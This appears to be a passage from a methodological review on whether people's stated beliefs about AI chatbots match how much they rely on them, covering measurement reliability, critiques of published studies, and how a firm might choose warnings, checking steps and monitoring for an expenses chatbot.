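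Interviews in *Digital Companionship* (2025) provide the closest evidence that users hold two conflicting views. Users said that conversations felt real at the time, but that on reflection they knew this was impossible. People leaving a cinema might say much the same about a film, so the feeling alone is weak evidence of a second belief. As with pretence, the evidence would be stronger if the feeling affected what people did outside the conversation. Fang and colleagues cite research in which dependent Replika users saw the chatbot as having needs that they had to meet. If someone who says a chatbot has no feelings cancels dinner so that it won't be lonely, a wish for comfort hardly explains what she did.

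An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers could recruit people who say that their chatbot understands nothing, and remind a random half of them of this just before a conversation about something upsetting. The other half would read an equally long reminder about something else, such as privacy. If the people reminded that the chatbot understands nothing got less comfort, that comfort would seem to depend on an impression of being understood, which they deny having. If both groups got the same comfort, the diary comparison would look more credible.

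### Telling attachment from harm

A gap between what people say about a chatbot and how they act toward it is not itself a sign of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. All of them believed the chatbot was sentient and felt a strong bond with it. What they said matched what they did, yet they were in far more trouble than many people who grieve over a chatbot they call "lines of code".

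Heavy or habitual use is also not enough to show emotional reliance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Distress at losing a chatbot is not enough either, because the Replika users expected to mourn their pets even more.

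The most useful measure is what people give up for the chatbot. Researchers should repeatedly count the friends and relatives each person is in touch with, and ask about lost sleep, abandoned activities and failed attempts to cut down, so that they can compare each person with herself over time. They should report these results separately from answers about seeking comfort, because two people may both say they could not bear to lose the chatbot while one still sees her friends every week and the other has stopped answering their calls.

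*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced human contact accounted for the link. The study corrected statistically for dropout, but it did not assign users to keep or give up their companions, so the link may not be causal. A person who becomes depressed may see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot did not contribute to the depression or the loss of contact.

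Human contact also varies for ordinary reasons. In the four-week trial, longer use was associated with a fall in contact, but the correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people. Researchers who find such a fall should ask what happened, because someone who has just moved to a new city may see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more until she makes new ones.

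## Checking whether the gap is real

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 200 bookkeepers agrees that their firm's chatbot understands the expenses rules, and how often each one switches to its answer after disagreeing with it. The two measures correlate at 0.37, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation could be this low because what bookkeepers say about the chatbot has little to do with how they use it, or because the two are closely related and she measured one of them badly.

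### How noise weakens a correlation

Measurement reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people when a researcher repeats it. It runs from 0, when the second ranking has nothing to do with the first, to 1, when the two are identical. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them, by an amount that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

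Suppose the true correlation between the bookkeepers' views and their advice-taking is 0.60. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, and the advice-taking rate, which rests on a handful of decisions, has a reliability of 0.45. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, which is 0.62, so the researcher should expect to observe 0.60 × 0.62, or 0.37. The bookkeepers' views would then seem to account for 14% of the variation in advice-taking when they actually account for 36%. Even if views and advice-taking were perfectly correlated, she should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.62.

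The formula also works backwards, since dividing 0.37 by 0.62 gives back 0.60. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, used it to correct the correlation between two tests of self-restraint, which rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They offered the corrected figures as illustrations, because the correction always raises a correlation and depends on uncertain estimates of reliability. With an observed correlation of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, the correction gives 1.12, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

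The correction also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. A bookkeeper in a good mood might rate the chatbot more highly and accept more of its advice that afternoon, which would make the observed correlation too high. The researcher should therefore report the raw correlation, both reliabilities and the corrected correlation. She can estimate the reliabilities by repeating each measure a few weeks later, or at least by comparing one half of a session with the other.

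### Strong effects that cannot rank people

An experiment can produce the same result every time and still be a poor measure of differences between people, which Hedge and colleagues call the reliability paradox. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they slow down when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Many laboratories repeated a set of well-known experiments, and all of them found the Stroop effect. Yet when Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of students twice, three weeks apart, the size of the slowdown had a reliability of only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other. A similar test with arrows had reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.57, while a questionnaire about impulsiveness had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

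The explanation lies in what reliability measures:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Experimenters want everyone to respond in much the same way, because that makes an average effect easy to detect. But then the measured differences between people are mostly noise.

The same thing can happen with advice. Suppose bookkeepers switch to the chatbot's answer 60% of the time on average, and the researcher observes ten disagreements per person. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, chance variation over ten decisions lowers reliability to about 0.86. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, reliability falls to about 0.30, and she would need 40 disagreements per person to raise it to 0.63. A single decision, such as the last question in Jones and colleagues' experiments with unreliable advisers, can show how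 groups differ but gives very little information about individuals.

Researchers can reduce the problem by observing more decisions and choosing questions that people answer differently. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of the colour and arrow tests that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials per test.

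### Weak correlations are normal

Noise is only part of the explanation. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) looks at large studies of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk-taking and creativity. In each field, questionnaires and behavioural tests meant to measure the same trait had average correlations between 0 and 0.20. Some of the behavioural tests were reliable but still correlated weakly with the questionnaires, and correcting for noise did not always strengthen the correlation.

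Dang and colleagues think people do different things when they take a test and when they fill in a questionnaire. On a test, they try their best with unusual material in a tightly controlled setting, and their performance is recorded. On a questionnaire, they think back over ordinary life and describe their usual behaviour as they see it. For example, manipulative and callous people report little empathy, but their traits are unrelated to their scores on reliable tests of it, so they seem able to empathise but not inclined to.

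A bookkeeper who knows she is in an experiment may weigh every piece of the AI's advice, then truthfully report that she copies most of its answers at work. The experiment shows how careful she can be, while her report describes what she usually does. The two measures also cover different lengths of time. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* points out that even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers far more of a person's life than one laboratory session.

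A correlation of 0.15 between people's views of AI and their reliance on it would be typical in psychology, so it can't by itself support the dual-beliefs hypothesis. Research on creativity also finds weak correlations, and hardly anyone explains them by saying that people hold two conflicting beliefs about how creative they are.

### Why subtracting does not work

Putting both measures on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracting one from the other gives each person a gap score with no clear meaning, because nobody has shown that a rating of 10 ought to go with following advice 10% of the time. The score can also hide differences between people. Suppose one bookkeeper rates the chatbot's understanding at 10 and takes its advice 60% of the time, and her colleague rates it at 40 and takes its advice 90% of the time. Both get a gap of 50, although the first is a sceptic who often follows the chatbot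 anyway and the second half-believes in it and almost always follows it.

Difference scores are usually noisier than the measures that go into them. If two measures have similar spreads, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.80 and the correlation between them is 0.20, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.75. If the correlation is 0.60, the reliability of the difference drops to 0.50. The more closely what people say matches what they do, the larger the share of the difference that is noise. In the arrow test, Hedge and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66 for response times in the two conditions, but only 0.40 for the difference between them.

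Subtracting one number from the other makes more sense when both are counts of the same thing. The researcher could ask people how many of their next 20 disagreements with the chatbot they expect to settle in its favour, then count how many they do. That would show how well people predict their own behaviour, but not what they think the chatbot understands.

### Putting the same people in one table

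Separate surveys can't establish a gap either. Suppose one survey finds that 70% of a firm's staff say the chatbot doesn't understand the expenses rules, and another finds that 60% copy its answers without checking. The share who do both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The table shows two invented firms of 100 people that fit both surveys.

| | Firm A: copy | Firm A: check | Firm B: copy | Firm B: check |
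|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say it understands the rules (30 people) | 18 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| Say it does not (70 people) | 42 | 28 | 30 | 40 |

In Firm A, 60% of those who say the chatbot understands copy its answers, and so do 60% of those who say it doesn't. In Firm B, the figures are 100% and 43%. Both firms have people who deny that the chatbot understands and copy it anyway, but what people say is closely tied to what they do only in Firm B.

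The researcher can then group those people by how many expenses questions out of 100 they expect the chatbot to get right. If 35 of the 42 in Firm A expect at least 95, they have a good reason to copy it. The other seven are worth interviewing, because they say that the chatbot doesn't understand the rules and often gets them wrong, yet they copy it anyway.

Some of the seven may have ticked the wrong box. Suppose that in a third firm 50 people think the chatbot understands and always copy it, and 50 think it doesn't and never copy it. Nobody is inconsistent, but if one person in ten in each group ticks the wrong box, the researcher will record 50 people as saying the chatbot doesn't understand, and five of them will be copying it.

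Research on unconscious perception has had the same problem. Researchers often selected participants who seemed unaware of something, such as a word flashed on a screen, and tested whether it had influenced them anyway. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns that this can produce false evidence of unconscious influence, because a noisy measure of awareness will class some aware people as unaware. *Progressing, not regressing* checked 18 experiments and found a reliable measure of awareness in only four.

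*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* describes how extreme scores become more moderate when researchers repeat the measure, which is a telltale sign of this problem. Anyone studying AI can check for it by asking people about understanding on two different days, then counting how many of those who flatly denied that AI understands the first time do so again, and how many of those who copy are among them.

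### Asking more than once, and in a different order

Repeated measures also show whether a person's words and conduct change together. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which doing worse than usual on a self-control task predicted snacking in the next hour, although people who did worse overall did not snack more. Similarly, a bookkeeper's rating of the chatbot might predict which weeks she checks its answers, even if ratings don't predict which bookkeepers check most.

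In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell by the same amount for the other. People's use of the aid followed its accuracy, but the two groups never differed in how much they said they trusted it, so reliance reflected the aid's accuracy better than stated trust did.

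Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe the opposite pattern, in which people who have seen an AI make mistakes report less trust but do not reduce their reliance to match. Only one of the six studies they reviewed deliberately introduced errors and measured what people did next, so the evidence for a general rule is weak. The drops in trust and reliance are also hard to compare, because one point on a trust scale has no natural equivalent in decisions.

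The order of the measures matters because each can affect the other. Someone who has just said that a chatbot understands nothing may feel obliged to resist its advice, and someone who has just followed its advice 20 times may conclude that she trusts it. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants answer the questionnaire before the task and half after it, as suggested earlier. The researcher can then also check whether belief and behavior are related in the same way in both halves.

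### Consciousness, intelligence and the population of Colombia

Colombatto and colleagues used several of these safeguards. In the summer of 2024, they used the answer-advice-answer design to ask American adults 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. Participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, but it came from people who had done the same task earlier, which let the researchers control its quality. The researchers excluded 82 people for failing too many attention checks, leaving a final sample of 410.

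A random half of the participants rated ChatGPT's mental states before the task, and the rest did so afterwards. The statements and the decisions came from the same people, who believed both were about the same system.

Forty-three per cent of participants said that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences, and participants switched to its answer in 58% of disagreements. These results don't contradict each other. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of decisions, and knowing that Germany has more people than Colombia doesn't require consciousness.

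The correlations are more informative.

| Rating of ChatGPT | Correlation with advice-taking |
|---|---|
| Trust in its advice on this task | 0.58 |
| Trust in its advice in general | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | −0.10 |

People's stated trust in ChatGPT was fairly closely related to how much they took its advice. The relation was stronger for the question about trusting it on this task than for the general question, as the principle of compatibility would predict. Higher ratings of its intelligence also went with more advice-taking, with about three percentage points more switching for every ten points on the rating. Higher ratings of its capacity for experiences such as fear and happiness were weakly associated with less advice-taking.

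These results rule out the broad claim that people's stated beliefs about AI are disconnected from how they use it. Ratings of AI's consciousness had almost no relationship with advice-taking, but there was little reason to expect one. A researcher who asked only about consciousness could have reported a gap and missed that people act on their beliefs about AI's intelligence. Neither rating was exactly about understanding, though the intelligence items on knowing and reasoning come closest.

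Noise is unlikely to have hidden a positive relation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking. The averages and spreads that Colombatto and colleagues report for the first and last 20 questions imply that the two halves correlate at about 0.78, which gives the whole task a reliability of about 0.88. The consciousness rating was a single question and was probably noisier. Even if its reliability were only 0.50, the corrected correlation would be −0.15. Correcting for noise can strengthen a correlation but can't change its sign. The Bayesian analysis did not distinguish a small negative relation from none, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one.

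#### A gap in the other direction

People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they did not follow it more. Trust and behaviour therefore differed in how they related to beliefs about consciousness, but they still correlated with each other at 0.58. Colombatto and colleagues' description of the result as a dissociation between self-reported trust and behaviour is too broad.

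To show such a difference, a researcher has to compare the two relations directly. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* argues that skipping this step has probably led brain researchers to overestimate how much people process unconsciously. Here, comparing the published correlations of 0.25 and −0.10 in about 410 people gives a t value of nearly 7, far larger than chance would produce.

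The mismatch in this study is real, but it runs in the opposite direction from the bookkeeper's. The people who attributed the most consciousness to ChatGPT expressed more trust in it than their behavior showed. Similarly, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT but took its advice less often.

#### What the study leaves open

The questions about trust always came last, so the order was only partly counterbalanced. Participants had just accepted or rejected ChatGPT's advice about 15 times each, and some may have judged their trust in it by those choices. The 0.58 is therefore probably higher than it would be if people had stated their trust first.

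The task also gave people little reason to be careful and little chance to learn. They were right 63% of the time both before and after seeing the advice, because the advice was no better than their own answers. They did not follow better advice more often, and they did not switch answers less often as the session went on. With no feedback on the right answers, they had little basis for judging the advice except their existing opinion of ChatGPT, which may be why their ratings predicted their decisions. Colombatto and colleagues also suggest that the capacity for emotions might matter more when the advice is about a relationship.

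*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) supports the result about intelligence. In its experiment, between 38% and 44% of participants went from approving an expert's position to rejecting it after talking with a chatbot. Among the several kinds of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted who switched, and that relation was barely statistically significant.

### Trust and use in older research

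Studies of older kinds of automation have mostly found weaker correlations than 0.58. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted an automated system and how much they used it, and found that the average correlation across people was low. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), collected 25 correlations that ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, which means trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use.

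The low average correlation is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems. The review included any trust questionnaire given at any point in a study, so many of the questions were probably a poor match for the behaviour. The 0.71 came from six people, and the same six people produced a correlation of −0.16 in another comparison. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the low average. If the reliabilities were 0.85 and 0.45, as in the invented example, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.24.

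Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that made a system more accurate, and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Holland and colleagues found that use changed and trust did not. Perhaps people adjust what they say and what they do at different speeds, depending on how serious a mistake is and how easy it is to see. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* mentions researchers who found such a mismatch with a chatbot and named it the "trust reliance paradox". The mismatch is less paradoxical given Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

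### When the published numbers do not fit

A correlation can also change sign when a researcher combines groups. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. For each claim, people saw an AI system's verdict and the documents it had used, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. One group also saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

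Across all 208 people, those who trusted the system more also tended to use its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.425. However, the reported correlations within the three groups are −0.17, −0.35 and −0.35. Taken at face value, these mean that more trusting people in each group tended to use the system less.

This can happen, and statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. If people trusted one version of a system far more than another and also used it far more, the combined data could slope upwards even though it sloped downwards within each version. But that takes large differences between the groups, and these groups were nearly identical in both trust and use. Their average trust was 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the verdicts 52%, 58% and 54% of the time. Based on the paper's tests, those differences could add at most about 0.01 to the combined correlation.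 Three negative correlations therefore can't produce 0.425, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two analyses. The three negative figures average −0.29, the same correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and using the documents. People who trusted the AI less used the documents more, as we would expect if they acted on what they said. The positive correlation is consistent with that result, and the apparent reversal is poor evidence of a gap.

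*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same figures but calls the trust scale behind the 0.425 "subjective reliance". The scale's ten items cover whether the system is competent, honest and well-intentioned, and whether the person would be comfortable acting on its output. Participants didn't rate how often they had relied on the system, so the 0.425 doesn't show how well people know their own reliance. Dang and colleagues warn against assuming that measures with the same name capture the same thing, or that measures with different names capture different things.

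*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists' trust in an AI system explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice, 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance, and 21% in relative self-reliance. But the test statistics printed beside the last two figures imply about 5.9% and 4.4%. The higher figures look like correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, written as percentages. Taken literally, they would make trust seem much more strongly linked to reliance on these two measures than on the first. The signs of the relationships are still informative, because dermatologists with more trust accepted more of the right advice and rejected less of the wrong advice.

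### A checklist for a claimed gap

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance work independently, because the graduate students in their study trusted people more than AI but relied more on AI. The table shows how that claim does on eight tests.

| Test | Result for Pal and colleagues' students |
|---|---|
| Would the statement and the act conflict if both were exactly as described? | Not necessarily. A student can think AI is bad at maths, ask it at 2 AM and check the answer. |
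| Did the same people supply both, about the same system? | The same people did, but part of the evidence for their reliance is their own account of their habits. |
| Do the statement and the act match in subject and setting? | Only partly. The doubts were about AI's competence, and the use included questions that students were embarrassed to ask a person. |
| Are both measures reliable enough to support a comparison between people? | Eight people are too few to tell. |
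| Would people recorded as doubting the system say so again? | Probably, since they explained their doubts in their own words. |
| Did the researchers vary the order? | Not for the explanations, which every student saw first without labels and then with them. |
| Did they compare the relations directly, and does the pattern hold within groups? | They compared two sources, people and AI. That cannot show whether the students who trusted AI least relied on it most. |
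| Does an ordinary reason explain what is left? | Yes. AI was available at night and would not judge them. |

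## Choosing measures for deployment decisions

An organization has to decide what to do with an AI system whether or not a gap passes those eight tests. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer, an accounting firm, wants to give all its staff a chatbot that answers questions about expenses. The firm has to decide whether to release it, what the screen should look like, what to record once people use it, and when to step in. It might decide differently depending on whether it looks at what staff say about the chatbot, what they do with its answers, or how the tax returns turn out.

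### Which measure should decide

Some researchers would put measures of behaviour and outcomes ahead of ratings. A bookkeeper's opinion of a chatbot does no harm until she acts on it, and ratings can mislead a firm about how people act. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave lower ratings to designs that made them think harder, although those designs reduced overreliance. A firm that chose the highest-rated design could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

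One argument for putting self-report first is that questionnaires usually rank the same people more consistently than behavioural tests do. Self-reports also show whether people endorse what they do. The firm can't tell from a log whether a bookkeeper who accepts 80% of answers is happy with that or wishes she had time to check more. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, so a high usage count may reflect a manager's instruction.

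Consistent measurement matters less when a firm is choosing between two designs than when it is ranking individuals, because the firm compares the designs using averages over hundreds of people. A questionnaire can also be consistent and still be a poor guide to who accepts wrong answers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measured *intended reliance* by asking people how willing they were to rely on a system for later tasks. This measure may help forecast how many people will use a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they will notice its mistakes.

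A firm that uses both kinds of measure still needs to know which to prioritise when they conflict. For work with right answers, behaviour and outcomes should take priority, and self-reports should help explain them. For example, two bookkeepers may accept the same wrong answer, one because she thinks the chatbot never makes mistakes on expenses and the other because she had only four minutes left. For companion apps, where there is no right answer, a user's own view of whether she wants to use the app less should count for much more, alongside what she gives up to use it. Implicit measures should not decide either case, because they predict behaviour too weakly.

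### A warning or a checking step

Suppose the firm's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, of which 2% are wrong. Staff accept 58% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones. The firm tries two changes on randomly chosen groups. One adds a line under every answer warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. The other makes staff open the relevant rule before they can copy an answer.

| | No change | Warning | Required check |
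|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 2,000 | 1,160 (58%) | 1,120 (56%) | 700 (35%) |
| Right answers accepted, of 98,000 | 83,300 (85%) | 83,300 (85%) | 78,400 (80%) |

The warning prevents 40 accepted errors and the check prevents 460, but if the firm went by trust ratings, it would conclude that the warning made staff more careful and that the check did nothing.

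The check also has a cost, because staff now reject 4,900 right answers that they would have accepted. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse an accepted error is than a rejected right answer:

break-even cost ratio = right answers lost / errors prevented = 4,900 / 460 ≈ 10.7

The check is therefore worthwhile only if accepting an error does about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That is plausible for tax, where rejecting a right answer means a few minutes with the rulebook and accepting an error can mean an amended return and a penalty. It is much less plausible for a chatbot that suggests email subject lines.

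The staff time a check takes makes it harder to justify. If the check adds 18 seconds to each answer, it takes 500 hours a year. If a rejected right answer costs £2 and an hour of staff time costs £20, an accepted error would have to cost about £43 for the check to pay for itself, compared with about £21 if the check took no extra time.

The ratio also depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. With the same acceptance rates, it would be about 2 if 10% of answers were wrong and about 43 if 0.5% were. In a laboratory experiment where half the advice is wrong, it would be about 0.2, so the check would look well worth using. Anyone using such an experiment to choose a design should recalculate the ratio with the real system's error rate.

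A single score for appropriate reliance would hide the choice of how to weigh different kinds of mistake. Staff handle 84,140 of the 100,000 answers correctly with no change and 79,700 with the check, so the check looks worse unless someone decides how serious each kind of mistake is. The warning adds almost no burden, so the firm may as well keep it, as long as nobody treats it as the safeguard.

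### Changing beliefs to change behaviour

If people's views of AI determined how much they relied on it, the firm could correct those views and skip the checking step. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested how far this works by randomly assigning 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained the mechanism that lets them produce text. Another presented them as tools for certain tasks, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

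Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos didn't shift these ratings. But the companion video did not increase trust in the models' output, which was 4.31 after that video and 4.77 after the tool video.

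Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to 604 new people, who also answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, Theta answered that it was and then that diving was completely banned.

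The companion video again led people to see more of a mind in language models, but it did not change how often they agreed with Theta. Agreement was 77% after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video.

The machine video did make one difference. Everyone agreed less often with answers that contradicted themselves (62%, against 85% for other answers), but people who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people vigilant. They may be right, but half of the contradictory answers were correct, so agreeing with fewer of them does not mean relying on the right ones. The change is also hard to attribute to beliefs about minds, because the machine video had not changed those beliefs in the earlier study, while the companion video changed them but not reliance.

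The study is a weak test of whether belief in AI's understanding ever matters, because beliefs moved by about half a point at most and the questions were factual, such as one about Portugal's population. Using the AI also affected people's beliefs. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive abilities at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who hadn't, a barely statistically significant difference.

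Descriptions of an AI may matter more in other kinds of work, such as the writing tasks studied in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026).

### Warnings

The evidence on warnings is mixed, and results depend on the wording and on how much people already relied on the system. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After answering, the students read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

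The title of that study is too strong for its result. Students in both groups hardly moved towards the advice, so the notice had little reliance to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, switching wasn't clearly a mistake either. The estimate was also so uncertain that the notice could have halved the odds of switching or doubled them.

More specific warnings have done better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a simulated AI that kept making the same kind of error. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, students who read about the 20% followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the AI's error later, when they worked without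 it.

A general warning also helped, but in the third experiment, people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked alone.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) examined the drawbacks of such measures. They had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. The experiment used the answer-advice-answer design, and the advice was right about half the time. The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

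| Form of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Hinting at the answer without stating it | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 points and on right advice by 14, which is a poor trade for any system that is usually right. The reminder seems to have improved both figures. But that was the only significant improvement in the balance between them among twelve comparisons across the two tasks, and the reminder had no similar effect in the bean task, so the result could easily be luck. Participants also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so asking them how sure they were would have helped little.

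*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that survey respondents disliked vague warnings about mistakes and preferred concrete advice such as "double-check for accuracy". A firm can use this to choose the wording that will annoy staff least, but it would still have to test whether they double-check.

### Making people stop and think

Other designs make people do something before they accept an answer. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 342 Chinese undergraduates answered 24 multiple-choice questions. A third of them worked alone, and a third consulted ChatGPT after giving a first answer. The rest consulted ChatGPT and then had to state their own reason, which part of its explanation rested on evidence, and what would make them reject it.

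ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time. Students who had to answer the three questions accepted 39.7% of its wrong recommendations, while students who only consulted it accepted 62.4%. The students who answered the questions took about 18 seconds longer per task. Their final accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 72.4% for students who only consulted ChatGPT and 65.8% for those who worked alone.

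It is unclear how much the questions reduced students' acceptance of right advice. Ren reports that both groups usually followed ChatGPT when it was right, but the published figures are inconsistent. Ren gives 0.59 as the share of final answers that matched ChatGPT's among students who only consulted it. But those students reached 72.4% accuracy while accepting 62.4% of the wrong advice, so they must have accepted at least 90% of the right advice, and at least 81% of their final answers must have matched. The 0.59 is probably the share of trials on which students changed their answer towards ChatGPT's, which Ren gives elsewhere as 58.6%. Judging by the accuracy figures alone, acceptance of right advice could have fallen by as much as 18 points, and a fall of 5 was enough to produce the ratio of 11 in the worked example.

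The questions also made self-reports more useful. With them, students' ratings of how much ChatGPT had influenced them correlated at 0.51 with whether their answers matched its advice, compared with 0.24 without the questions.

Extra steps can make people drop out. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the British behavioural research company BIT, reports an experiment in which adults in the UK and US made a series of decisions. Some had no chatbot, some could choose to use one, and some had to send it at least one message before answering. A final group had to use a chatbot that refused to give answers and asked reflective questions instead. The share who finished was 94% with no chatbot, 83% with an optional one, 70% with a compulsory one and 65% with the reflective one. Most of the loss came from having to use a chatbot and wait for it, and the reflective questions added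 only five percentage points.

People who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and BIT warns that some of its results could shrink or reverse if the dropouts were unusual enough. Employees rarely abandon a task, but they can bypass a step. If 35% of the firm's staff avoided the check by asking a chatbot on their phones, and accepted errors as often as before, the check would prevent about 300 errors a year instead of 460.

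Information about particular answers seems more promising than general instruction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's record mattered only when people learned the right answers. General training is not enough by itself. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned worse about diagnoses. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

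### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | What should settle it | What to ask people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the system for a kind of work | Results with the system compared with results without it | How accurate they expect it to be, and what else they would use it for |
| Which interface to ship | Acceptance of right and wrong answers, time taken, and how many people avoid the step | Which design they would keep, and why they skip steps |
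| What to monitor | Acceptance of known errors, and errors in finished work | Whether they checked a particular recent answer |
| When to step in | Limits that the firm set before release | Their own account, before anyone changes how they work |

The firm should have staff answer a sample of real expenses questions with and without the chatbot, and release it for expenses questions only if the results are better with it. The decision can't be based on how often people accept wrong answers, because Ren's students accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong advice and still did better than students who worked alone, while Vicente and Matute's participants did worse with AI than without it. What people say about the chatbot's understanding is also useful, because someone who thinks it understands tax in general may ask it about inheritance, which the test didn't cover.

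A firm choosing an interface should count everyone it assigned to each design, including those who found a way around it. Acceptance rates work better for questions with definite answers than for drafting. For letters and reports, the firm can count the errors that remain in the finished document.

Monitoring is harder because someone has to know which answers were wrong. The firm needs roughly 370 wrong answers to estimate their acceptance rate to within about five percentage points. At an error rate of 2%, an accountant would have to check 18,500 answers to find that many. Planting 370 known errors among the real answers takes far less work.

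The firm could also log how people work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people using a chatbot with planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often pasted in whole paragraphs and didn't try to understand the task first. These habits can be an early sign of overreliance if the firm also knows how good the drafts were.

The firm should set its limits for stepping in before release, using the costs from the worked example, and apply them to groups before individuals. Suppose 200 bookkeepers each accept 35% of wrong answers in the long run, and each sees ten planted errors. About 19 of them will accept six or more by chance alone and look dangerously careless. Most of those would probably do better on a second set of tests, even without training.

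### What the rules require

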